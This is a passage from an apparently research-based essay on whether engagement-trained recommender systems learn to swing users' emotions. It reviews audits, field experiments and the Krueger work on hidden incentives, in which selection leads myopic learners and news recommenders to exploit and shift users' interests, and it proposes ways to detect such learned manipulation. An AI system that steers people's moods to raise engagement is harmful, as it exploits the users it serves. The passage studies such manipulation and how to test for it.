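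This system has limited ways to alternate emotions. It sets weights rather than choosing individual videos, and it has a detailed record of only the three previous requests. It could still raise the weight on comments for one batch and on long views for the next, which might produce six angrier videos followed by six calmer ones. The published results cover how often people returned, but not what they watched.

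Newer systems at Kuaishou also use reinforcement learning, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they are trained for long-term engagement. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the generative recommender OneRec handles a quarter of the requests in Kuaishou's two main apps and has raised the time people spend in them by 0.54% and 1.24%. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that OneRec is trained with a reward model, a separate model that scores possible lists of videos so that the recommender can learn to prefer the better ones. In *OneMall*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a related system for Kuaishou's online shopping, where the ranking model provides the reward. If that ranking model predicts only the immediate response, reinforcement learning just trains the recommender to maximise that prediction.

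A platform can also look ahead without reinforcement learning by training an ordinary prediction model on later behaviour. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, did this in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), which uses labels that record whether somebody returned to a saved image on the same day or within seven days. Its newer *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) also describes training on rewards that arrive after the recommendation. In the mood example, a model that predicted total minutes for the next two items would rank the upsetting item higher, because it leads to 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 minutes, while two pleasant items make 2.0.

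The objection to Russell was largely fair when he wrote, but it has become weaker because several large platforms now reward recommendations for what happens later. Jain and colleagues complain that most recommenders based on reinforcement learning are rewarded for engagement and neglect emotional stability. They fear this will let sensational content dominate. Their warning is about emotional intensity, but the same neglect would also leave emotional swings unchecked.

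### How selection adds a horizon

A company can also give a myopic ranker a longer horizon without changing how it trains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points and raises the next one by 1 point. The upsetting item has the same structure, since it reduces engagement by 0.3 minutes now and adds 0.8 minutes to the next item. A learner with γ = 0 is supposed to ignore the later reward and never cooperate. Such learners almost never cooperated when trained individually with REINFORCE, but with Q-learning they kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. The Q-learning learners mostly repeated their last choice, so the reward for cooperating once often arrived as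 they cooperated again and was credited to the second choice.

The researchers then trained many of the REINFORCE learners in parallel and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. This technique, population-based training, is a common way to tune machine-learning systems. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. No learner received credit for the later reward during its own training, but those that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their earlier choices at the time of selection, so more of them survived.

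Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news service. As in the study of user tampering, the researchers built in the ways recommendations could change people: showing a type of article made readers more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. Selecting among 20 recommenders every ten steps produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Because the effects on readers were built in, the result concerns only whether selection leads recommenders to exploit them. Krueger and colleagues did not study emotional alternation, and neither did Kasirzadeh and Evans or Williams and colleagues.

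Companies choose between versions of their feeds with A/B tests, which show different versions to random groups of users. Suppose version A shows only pleasant items, while version B has a rule for increasing variety that makes one item in every ten upsetting and always follows it with a pleasant one. With the watching times from the mood example, a user spends 10 minutes on ten items from version A. Ten items from version B take 0.7 + 1.8 + 8.0 = 10.5 minutes, counting the upsetting item, the pleasant one after it and the other eight. The ranking model still correctly predicts that the upsetting item will do worse than a pleasant one, but the test measures the whole session, in which version B gets 5% more watching time.

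The length of the test is then the horizon. Suppose a fully alternating feed keeps people on for 25% longer each day but makes an extra 1% of the remaining users leave for good every day.

| Length of test | Total minutes compared with a pleasant-only feed |
|---|---|
| 14 days | +17.2% |
| 28 days | +9.5% |
| 60 days | −5.7% |

A company that judged the alternating feed by total minutes would adopt it after two or four weeks and reject it after two months. It could avoid adopting the feed by mistake if it also counted users, since about a quarter of them would have left by the end of the fourth week.

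Real tests vary in length and in what they measure. Pinterest tested its model of later rewards on 1.5% of its home-feed traffic for three to four weeks, and reported time spent and daily, weekly and monthly active users. Its test of the model that predicts returns to saved images lasted two months, with about 12 million users in each group. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a long-term test on 10% of Kuaishou's users that detected a 0.069% rise in daily users, with a margin of error from 0.01% to 0.13%. Tests this sensitive could favour one version of a system over another even if emotional swings gave it only a very small benefit.

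People usually stay in the same group throughout a long test, so each version keeps serving users it has already influenced. Krueger and colleagues reduced cooperation in their game by rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, the next one benefited. A company could similarly move users between versions of a feed every day, but then it couldn't measure the long-term effects of either version. Rotation also didn't work well in the simulated news service.

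Selection is a much cruder way to search than training. A company may compare dozens of versions, which differ in many ways besides emotion, while a model can learn from billions of responses. Tests can't favour alternation unless some versions happen to alternate more than others.

### A boost that outlasted itself

An experiment that Luo and colleagues reported in June 2026 shows how long the effects of a small change can last. For one week in the spring of 2022, a large Chinese video platform tried to persuade people to go to bed. It had recorded short videos of 28 celebrities kindly telling viewers that it was late, and it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user after one such video appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 others.

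The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, people in the boosted group used the app 14.75% more in the small hours and 2.18% more overall, though only 18.5% of them saw a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. Overall use was between 0.8% and 1% higher for the next six weeks, and late-night use was 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities and related entertainment. In their explanation, the boost made it show content it would not otherwise have shown, and it learned from the users' response. In support of this, they found that the boosted group's recommendations changed after the campaign, with the largest gains generally in categories that had previously appeared alongside celebrity content. People also watched a larger share of what the app recommended,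 which is consistent with better recommendations.

It is more certain that the effect persisted than that this explanation is correct. The share of celebrity entertainment in people's feeds rose by only 1.5% of its previous level during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by almost 4% in both periods. Users who had previously seen more celebrity content did not differ statistically significantly from those who had seen less. People who stayed up late for a week may also have kept doing so out of habit, and games may be more popular at night. The researchers consider habit an unlikely explanation because the feed changed across many categories, but using the feed at different hours could itself change the mix.

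The reminders were friendly and had nothing to do with emotional swings, but the experiment suggests that an item can increase later engagement by giving the system new information about the user, even if the user doesn't change. An upsetting video might do this by revealing an interest in true crime, for example. A system rewarded for later engagement would credit the video whether viewing rose because of that information or because of the contrast in mood. Even a reliable rise in viewing after upsetting videos would therefore not show that the contrast caused it.

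## What do audits and experiments on real feeds show?

Outsiders can study what a commercial recommender system shows people, though they can't inspect what it has learned. In an audit, researchers record the recommendations that real or simulated users receive and compare them with a baseline, such as a chronological feed. In a field experiment, they change the feeds of randomly chosen users and measure the effects. X suits both methods because its users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

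### Anger on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) that Twitter's ranking system favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents. The audit ran from 11 to 27 February 2023 and involved 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

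Milli and colleagues used a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that the participant couldn't read them yet. They also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility to the other side.

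| Rating | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets and sadder than about 59%. The researchers also asked GPT-4, a language model, to judge each tweet author's emotions and politics from the text. Its answers showed the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how participants read their opponents' tone.

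The increase in sadness is a little surprising, because sad language made people stop reading the articles that Berger, Moe and Schweidel studied. Perhaps sadness reduces engagement less on Twitter, where a tweet takes a few seconds to read and bad news can draw sympathetic replies.

Milli and colleagues found that readers of the ranked tweets reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, because platforms test their systems for whether users come back. A system that favours intense emotion of any kind would produce this result, and larger emotional swings as a side effect.

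To check whether people simply like emotional tweets, the researchers asked participants about each tweet separately. A chronological feed is a poor guide to what people would choose, because following an account brings in its dull tweets as well as its lively ones. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. When the researchers built a timeline of the tweets each person most wanted to see, it contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to opponents. It may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader, which some people would consider a fault.

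The audit doesn't show that anger kept anyone on the site. Milli and colleagues cite randomised tests by Twitter in which people spent more time there with the ranked timeline, but that timeline differed from the chronological one in many ways besides anger. The readers' reactions also can't show the effect of the order the system chose, because the researchers shuffled the tweets.

### Posts that conflict with people's values

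People often respond to a post because they object to it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the feeds of 715 X users. According to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an account by Stanford HAI, which helped fund the work, participants first completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's Following feed, which comes from accounts they chose, and in their For You feed, which X's ranking system selects.

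Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with, which the system treats as a sign that they want more. This most likely happens through replies, which are the natural way to argue with a stranger. Stanford HAI singles out replies among the responses that X rewards, and X's published ranking formulas weight them much more heavily than likes.

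The study was observational and compared two feeds that users already had, so a gap between them could have other causes. The For You feed includes posts by strangers, while people presumably follow accounts that share at least some of their values. Even a random selection of strangers' posts would therefore tend to fit a user's values less well than the Following feed.

A post can also conflict with a viewer's values without being unpleasant. A video of somebody's new yacht may clash with a viewer's belief in humility and still be fun to watch. A feed that mixes agreeable posts with infuriating ones will cause emotional swings, but Epstein and colleagues measured how well posts matched people's values, not how the mood changed from one post to the next.

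### Switching the ranking on and off

Random assignment gives firmer evidence of what a ranked feed does to people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that ran from July to September 2023. They randomly assigned X users in the United States to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

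About three-quarters of the participants had used the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had used the chronological feed. The experiment could therefore separately test switching the ranking on for chronological-feed users and switching it off for ranked-feed users.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on (1,206 people in the comparison) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people in the comparison) |
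|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |

The only statistically significant changes were increases in engagement and in conservative views after people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who did not.

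Switching on the ranked feed had no detectable effect on well-being, which the survey measured as satisfaction with life. The 95% range estimated from the published *p*-value runs from an improvement of about 0.04 standard deviations to a worsening of about 0.10, which rules out a large average effect on life satisfaction. However, somebody could swing between laughter and anger many times a day and still report the same satisfaction with life as a whole. A minority could also have been harmed without much change in the average, and the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

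The result for political hostility seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which ranked tweets worsened people's opinion of their opponents. But the audit recorded reactions immediately after each tweet, while Gauthier and colleagues asked about general attitudes after several weeks. A tweet can annoy someone briefly without changing their general attitude toward political opponents. Emotional reactions to a feed may also fade quickly, in which case a survey at the end of a study would miss them.

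Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds, giving 268,532 posts from each kind of feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the ranked posts and 42% of the chronological ones. Political activists supplied 27% and 22%, and news organisations 11% and 27%. A feed with more entertainment, more activism and less news might well change mood more often, but we can't tell from the published analysis, which classifies posts by politics and account type.

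The same posts allow a rough estimate of how much replies contribute to a post's score. Those in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes and 722 comments, or about one comment for every 18 likes. The formula that Twitter published earlier in 2023 gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If the system predicts replies and likes in the same ratio as the public counts, replies would contribute about one and a half times as much as likes to a typical score.

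Posts in the ranked feed had only slightly more comments relative to likes than posts in the chronological feed, at 5.5 per 100 likes compared with 5.2. This comparison is crude because a few enormously popular posts dominate the averages, and because public totals don't reveal X's predictions about whether a particular user will reply. Still, it shows no sign of a strong general preference for posts that start arguments.

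The experiment also shows a weakness in using chronological feeds as a baseline. People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Similarly, earlier recommendations may have led participants in the Twitter audit to follow angrier accounts. If so, their chronological tweets were already angrier than they would otherwise have been, and the audit understates the ranking's total effect.

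For a 2025 paper in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues reranked posts within the feed instead of replacing the whole feed. Gauthier and colleagues describe a browser extension that moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down. This influenced affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the opposing party compared with their own. The contrast with the seven-week experiment suggests that moving hostile posts can have an effect that a general change of feed doesn't.

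This experiment isn't evidence about alternation, because moving hostile posts down the feed changes how much hostility people see as well as the order of posts. A user who leaves after 50 posts will never see a hostile post that the extension has moved to position 200.

### Two audits of YouTube

Two teams studied the emotions in YouTube's recommendations and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that the system reinforces anger, and the other found that it leads viewers away from anger. Neither team says when it collected its data, so YouTube may have changed its system between the two studies, but the teams also simulated very different viewers.

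Habib and Nithyanand created 560 simulated accounts, most of which had an assigned preference, such as anger or positive sentiment. Each account began with a video about news, fitness or gaming, or with one picked at random. It then chose whichever of YouTube's next 20 suggestions had the transcript that best matched its preference, and repeated this for about 100 videos. Control accounts chose at random. As a further check, some accounts had a meaningless preference for transcripts with a high proportion of the letter "h".

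The table compares the average recommendations to each group with those to the control accounts, scored for the preference in question.

| Starting video | Anger | Positive sentiment | Letter "h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | +138% | +49% | +32% |
| Fitness | +271% | +41% | +27% |
| Gaming | +116% | +4% | +25% |
| Random | +90% | +46% | +20% |

All four results for anger are statistically significant, and so are those for positive sentiment, except in gaming. For the letter "h", only the gaming result is significant.

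If angry words are rare to begin with, even a small increase is a large percentage, which can make anger look special. Measured in standard deviations, the increases in anger (0.48), positive sentiment (0.53) and the letter "h" (0.48) were almost the same for accounts that started from random videos. Anger stood out more for accounts that started from fitness videos, rising by 1.11, compared with 0.50 for positive sentiment and 0.29 for the letter "h". YouTube presumably doesn't select videos by their spelling, but an account that keeps choosing transcripts full of one letter may end up with certain speakers or subjects, and YouTube then suggests similar videos. Habib and Nithyanand acknowledge that the same could be true of anger.

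Most of the effect seems to have come from the video on screen rather than the account's history. When the researchers requested recommendations for the same angry videos without signing in, the results were about 6% to 9% angrier than the personalised recommendations. They also checked what YouTube suggested alongside a fixed set of unrelated videos, so that only the account's history could affect the suggestions. With news videos, accounts with a history of watching angry videos received suggestions 14% angrier than the controls did. The increases for gaming and random videos were 6% and 7%, and neither was statistically significant.

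The researchers suggest that personalised recommendations may be less extreme because YouTube also aims for diversity, novelty or long-term user retention. Any of these could introduce some contrast. But the system generally followed an angry video with more anger, which is closer to repetition than to alternation.

The simulated accounts would not have revealed much about alternation anyway. They always chose the video that best matched their preference, however much anger or humour they had already watched, so YouTube could not have learned from their behaviour that a change of mood would keep them watching. Viewers also pick just one video from the Up Next list, so its order isn't the order in which they watch.

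The second audit, *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), used a program with no preferences. The program opened videos about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea without signing in and with an empty viewing history. In Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, it scrolled through 50 recommendations and watched each for 3, 15 or 60 seconds. For ordinary long videos, it collected the first five recommendations, then the first five for each of those, and so on for several rounds.

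A language model then scored the text attached to each video for seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Anger fell in both formats, and in Shorts it went from about 0.3 to just under 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Joy rose in both, by almost five times as much in Shorts as in long videos. The titles, descriptions and transcripts of long videos became more neutral, while the text of Shorts became less neutral. Average toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, rose slightly but stayed close to zero.

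Dagtas and colleagues conclude that YouTube actively steers viewers away from material that makes them angry. A simpler explanation is that their starting videos were about a territorial dispute and so were unusually angry. If the next recommendations were typical YouTube videos, they would be less angry and more joyful even if the system took no account of emotion. Starting from children's cartoons might have produced the opposite trend.

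The emotion scores for Shorts are also uncertain. Most of the clips had music and no speech, so the model could use only their titles and descriptions, which can differ in tone from the video.

The two audits are therefore compatible. YouTube may recommend more angry videos to a viewer who keeps choosing them, and drift towards popular, pleasant ones for a viewer who watches whatever comes next. Real viewers fall somewhere in between and, unlike the two programs, have moods that partly determine what they choose.

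### "Mood swings" in users' own words

The most direct descriptions of emotional swings in feeds come from users. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven design workshops held between March and July 2024 with 21 people who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. Their average age was 25.5, and more than half used Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. In groups of two to four, they discussed how their feeds affected them, then designed a feed that would suit them better.

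Participants complained of sudden emotional shifts they could not prepare for, which they often called "mood swings". One described a feed that ranged from happy moments to messy break-ups. Another often opened an app to find a "heavy video" about mental health, which could affect their mood for the rest of the day. Several of the participants' designs separated different kinds of material, for example by giving posts about mental health their own feed.

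They disliked having no control over when heavy videos appeared, but they didn't want to remove every unexpected change. A video that clashed with their mood could still be a welcome discovery, or reassure them that somebody else had the same problem.

They believed that companies exploit people's attention for profit, but they mostly blamed sudden changes of mood on the system ignoring emotion and treating a break-up and a birthday the same way. On that theory, emotional swings happen because nothing prevents them. A system that had learned to use them would have to be sensitive to emotion, at least indirectly.

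Reports like these show that some people experience abrupt changes of mood in their feeds, find them distressing and would like more control. Milton and colleagues recruited people with mental illness, whom they expected to suffer more from badly designed feeds, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The reports also can't show that swings happen more often than they would by chance. People are more likely to remember a video of an accident that came after a video of a wedding than the forty unremarkable videos before them, and random sequences contain plenty of such contrasts.

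The term "mood swings" is also ambiguous. Participants mostly used it for changes in the feed, but the researchers also describe people wanting to adjust their feed when their own mood started to swing. A person with an unstable mood may find a steady feed unbearable one hour and comforting the next. Participants described getting stuck watching material that upset them, but they couldn't say whether they would have left sooner if the feed had been emotionally consistent.

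### Which studies measured order?

None of the studies above measured the order of emotions in a feed. The table sorts them by what they did measure.

| Measured | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional intensity | Milli and colleagues | Readers felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with ranked tweets |
| Negativity | Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations |
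| Negativity | Habib and Nithyanand | Accounts that chose angry videos received recommendations 90% to 271% angrier than controls |
| Negativity | Dagtas and colleagues | Recommendations became less angry and more joyful after videos about a territorial dispute |
| Mismatch with values or wishes | Epstein and colleagues | Posts that conflicted with users' values were more likely to reach the For You feed |
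| Mismatch with values or wishes | Milli and colleagues | Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected |
| Order of emotions | None | Participants in the workshops of Milton and colleagues described it from memory |
| None of these | Gauthier and colleagues | Switching the ranking on raised engagement, with no detectable effect on well-being |
| None of these | Piccardi and colleagues | Moving hostile posts up or down influenced affective polarisation |

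The experiment that randomly removed videos from TikTok's sequence came nearer to measuring order, but it didn't record the emotions in them.

Some of the studies collected data that might answer the question. Gauthier and colleagues recorded 100 posts from each feed, which would be especially useful if the files preserve their order, because researchers could score each post for valence and calculate volatility. The chronological feed would be an imperfect comparison because the two feeds contain different posts.

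Dagtas and colleagues plotted emotion by position, but they averaged across many sequences, which can hide alternation completely. For example, if one feed goes + − + − and another goes − + − +, both alternate at every step, but their average is zero at every position.

Evidence that a feed has become more negative also doesn't show how the ranking system orders posts. Suppose 10% of the posts in an otherwise pleasant feed are upsetting, and they appear at random. About 18% of pairs of neighbouring posts will then differ in valence. If the system doubles the share of upsetting posts to 20%, that figure rises to 32%, even if the system has learned nothing about order. Once more than half the posts are upsetting, adding more makes swings less frequent. A feed that has become angrier may therefore alternate more or less often than before, depending on where it started.

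The YouTube audit did show one regular emotional pattern. When the program watched each Short for 60 seconds, anger dropped sharply and neutral emotion rose at every fifth video. Dagtas and colleagues found that these videos were advertisements.

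## How could one tell a learned strategy from a coincidence?

The dip in anger at every fifth YouTube Short came from advertisements, so even a very regular emotional pattern can have nothing to do with learning. If a feed does swing between pleasant and upsetting posts, the user may like both kinds, engineers may have written a rule that mixes them, or the mixture may come from what people post.

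### Other sources of swings

Mixed tastes are the simplest explanation for emotional swings in a feed. Someone who watches comedy and follows a war will be shown both, and the mood of the feed will change often even if the order is random.

Written rules can do more than this, because they act directly on the order of videos. TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) states that the app won't recommend two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. Grover and Wang, who run product teams at TikTok, later explained that the company limits runs of sad videos with software that looks for repeated themes among the videos it could recommend and replaces some of them with videos about other topics. TikTok made more than 15 updates to these systems in a year.

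A rule about creators can also separate moods if each creator sticks to one mood. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, give a reason to expect this. In their model, each producer of content divides their effort among hidden features like those that matrix factorisation finds, and tries to maximise engagement. A closer match with a user's tastes pays twice, since the system shows the content more often and the user engages more with it. Under the simplest rule for choosing content, a producer's expected engagement from one user is

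x × x ÷ (x + S) = x² ÷ (x + S)

where x is how well the producer's content matches the user and S is the total for all rivals.

Suppose one user wants uplifting posts, another wants infuriating ones, and S is 1 for both. A producer who makes only infuriating posts earns 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 from the second user and nothing from the first. One who splits their effort equally earns 0.25 ÷ 1.5 from each, or 0.33 in total. Acharya and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about users' tastes, that every producer concentrates on a single feature at equilibrium (when no producer can gain by changing course alone). If each user wants only one kind of content, producers split in proportion to demand, so if 60% of users want uplifting posts and 40% want infuriating ones, about 60% of producers will make uplifting posts. A newcomer who likes both equally would then get a 60/40 mixture, and 48% of neighbouring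 pairs of posts would differ in mood.

The recommender system affects what producers make. In simulations based on film ratings, producers all made the same popular kind of content when the system chose almost at random. The more strictly it picked the best match for each user, the more they specialised. A ranking system can therefore make the supply of content more varied without having learned anything about variety. The model behind these simulations assumes that tastes are fixed and that producers control their content precisely, and the content features in it needn't be emotions. It also doesn't include any effect of the order in which users see content, so it can explain a mixed feed but not an alternating one.

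### What posters learn

There is good evidence that real social media users learn which emotions get likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, then tested whether likes and shares for outraged tweets predicted more outrage from the same user the next day.

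Users whose outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares expressed only 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The effect was smaller among people who had used Twitter for longer, who may already have learned what their followers reward. It was also fairly specific to outrage. Of the two groups studied, the politically engaged one showed a smaller effect for negative language in general, and the other showed none.

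Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether likes and the tweets people see cause them to post more outrage. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often as the task went on. After a feed in which three-quarters of the tweets were outraged, participants favoured outrage on their first choice by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen only neutral tweets favoured neutral ones. Because the task rewarded people for likes, the results show more clearly that people can learn this way than how often they do.

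Brady and colleagues point out that the ranking system influences what posters learn, since a post that reaches more people can collect more likes. Posters may therefore keep supplying outrage for some time after a company retrains its ranker. They can change the mix of moods across the available posts, or how emotion rises and falls within a single post, but they have little control over the order of posts in other people's feeds.

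### Shuffling the order

Researchers can control for the mix of pleasant and upsetting posts by comparing the order a platform served with random orders of the same posts. Four pleasant and four upsetting posts have 70 possible orders if posts of the same kind are treated as interchangeable.

| Changes of mood among eight posts | Number of orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 18 |
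| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 |

If a session has eight posts, four of each mood, a random order changes mood four times on average. Only two of the 70 possible orders (2.9%) alternate throughout, so perfect alternation in a single session would be mildly surprising. It would mean little if researchers had searched through hundreds of sessions to find it. They should decide in advance which sessions to use, then compare the average number of changes with four. If a ranker changed mood between 60% of consecutive posts in such sessions, compared with 57% by chance, about 300 sessions from different users would usually be enough to detect the difference.

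The sessions must include every post the platform served, not just those the user stayed to see. Suppose a feed is in random order, but people leave as soon as they see two upsetting posts in a row. For people who reach a ninth post, only five of the 70 orders of the first eight are possible, and those five average 6.4 changes. The record would show strong alternation caused entirely by people leaving.

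A spacing rule can have the same effect. If all four upsetting posts come from one account, and the platform never shows two posts from the same account in a row, only the same five orders are allowed. Two of them alternate throughout, so the chance of perfect alternation rises from 2.9% to 40%. A fairer comparison would shuffle the posts only into orders that obey the platform's known rules. It would also account for topics, because a feed that often switches between topics with different moods will switch mood too.

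### Changing the system

Shuffling can show that an order is unlikely to be random, but not why it occurred. To find out why, someone has to change the system and see whether the alternation continues. In the table, "excess" means the number of mood changes above the average for shuffled orders.

| Explanation | Excess in the served order? | With spacing rules off | After retraining with a reward blind to order |
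|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tastes | No | Still none | Still none |
| Mixed supply, including posters who have learned | No | Still none | Still none |
| Spacing rules | Yes | Disappears | Remains |
| Learned strategy | Yes | Usually remains | Disappears |

Switching off the spacing rules is the easiest of these changes. A company could do it without affecting anyone, by recalculating the order of posts for stored requests with the rules removed. If the excess disappears, the rules were necessary for it, though they may not have been the whole cause. When several posts load at once, a ranker's learned preference for contrast may produce alternation only when combined with a spacing rule, so the company should test the learned model and the rules separately and together.

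The most direct test of learning is to retrain the model with a reward that ignores the order of posts. The company would credit each post with its average response across all the posts that might come before it, instead of the response it got on a particular occasion. In the earlier example of 40 items, every item would earn 1.2 minutes, whatever preceded it. If the new model alternates as much as the old one, the payoff from alternation wasn't the reason for the pattern. If several models trained with the ordinary reward alternate, and several trained with the reward that ignores order don't, the pattern depends on that payoff.

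Even then, the gain in engagement might come from a change of topic that happens to bring a change of mood. To isolate the effect of mood, the company would remove only the part of the response that depends on the previous post's mood and keep the effects of that post's topic, author and length.

Varying how far ahead the system counts engagement would then show what kind of strategy it had learned. If alternation is just as strong when the system counts only the next response, each change of mood increases engagement immediately. If alternation appears only when later engagement counts, the system is giving up some attention now for more later.

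### Who can run these tests?

Researchers outside the platform can do the shuffling with data donations, in which users download their own records and share them. The researchers can then score each post for valence. These records often list what a person watched rather than everything the platform served, so the problem of people leaving still applies. A browser extension that saves the whole feed avoids this problem.

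Researchers could test this more directly with simulated accounts. One group of accounts could watch every video for the same length of time, while another watches for longer whenever the mood changes but has the same average watch time. If the second group's feeds come to alternate more between moods, the system is responding to the extra watch time that follows a change. If the two groups' feeds stay alike, the system may still have learned a single strategy from its real users and applied it to everyone. Platforms also try to detect automated accounts and may treat them differently.

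X's May 2026 release makes another test possible because it includes a small, trained version of the ranking model that anyone can download. Researchers could give this model two histories that differ only in whether the last post was pleasant or upsetting, then compare its predictions for the same new post. Any difference would have to come from the history. However, the small model may not behave like the live one, and a difference in score doesn't translate directly into a difference in the feed. For example, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute warned against reading this as two to four times the reach.

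Researchers can't switch off rules in the live feed, retrain the model or vary its time horizon without the platform's cooperation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that companies rarely let researchers monitor the effects of their systems, since the findings could damage the companies' reputations.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to platform data that don't depend on a company's goodwill. Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions can get publicly accessible data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For other data, a national regulator has to vet the researchers and approve their request. Their work must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being. Under the European Commission's detailed 2025 rules, researchers can request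 data such as records of what individuals saw and the results of A/B tests.

A vetted research team could shuffle the recorded order of the items shown to a large sample of users, and might find an old test in which the company had changed its spacing rules. Regulators can also require a platform to explain how its recommender system works and how the company tests it. But the company can object to a researcher's request that would expose trade secrets, and Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't give researchers the right to make a company retrain a model.

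### A trial with random order

*Emotions and Social Media Content* (Noy, 2026) describes a trial that uses no ranker and shows short videos in random order. It is due to run until the end of 2026 with 200 Americans aged 18 to 30 who regularly use TikTok, Instagram Reels or YouTube Shorts. Each participant earns money for scrolling through the videos for up to 30 minutes. A third of the videos are political, a third feature people viewers might envy, and the rest are about other things. For each video, participants either tick the emotions it triggered or record a short voice message about it. Noy calculates an index from the ticked answers, adding one point for each positive emotion and subtracting one for each negative emotion.

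The trial mainly aims to compare types of video, but its random order would also let researchers test for contrast by checking whether people feel better about the same kind of video when it follows a political one. Noy expects each participant to watch about 60 videos. If half of the participants tick boxes, each of the nine combinations of one type followed by another will occur about 650 times, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.16 standard deviations between two combinations. Since five to ten people see each video, researchers could also use other viewers' answers to judge whether the previous video was pleasant. This would be better than using its category, because some political videos are funny.

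The trial is less suited to testing whether contrast holds people's attention. Participants have a reason to stay for the full half hour, and engagement isn't among the registered outcomes, though the time they spend on each video may give some indication. Stopping to name an emotion after each video could also weaken that video's effect on how they respond to the next one. Because the videos are shown in random order, the results can't show what any platform has learned.

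Noy's project also has the viewing histories of about 390 young Americans on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. If the histories preserve the order of videos, researchers could look for alternation in real feeds.

### An incentive to control mood

A system that has learned to alternate between bad news and light videos may be responding to people's moods or using them. Someone who has just seen bad news may want something light, and a ranker that then supplies it is responding to that mood. A ranker is using people's moods if it shows the bad news because that will make the light video more welcome.

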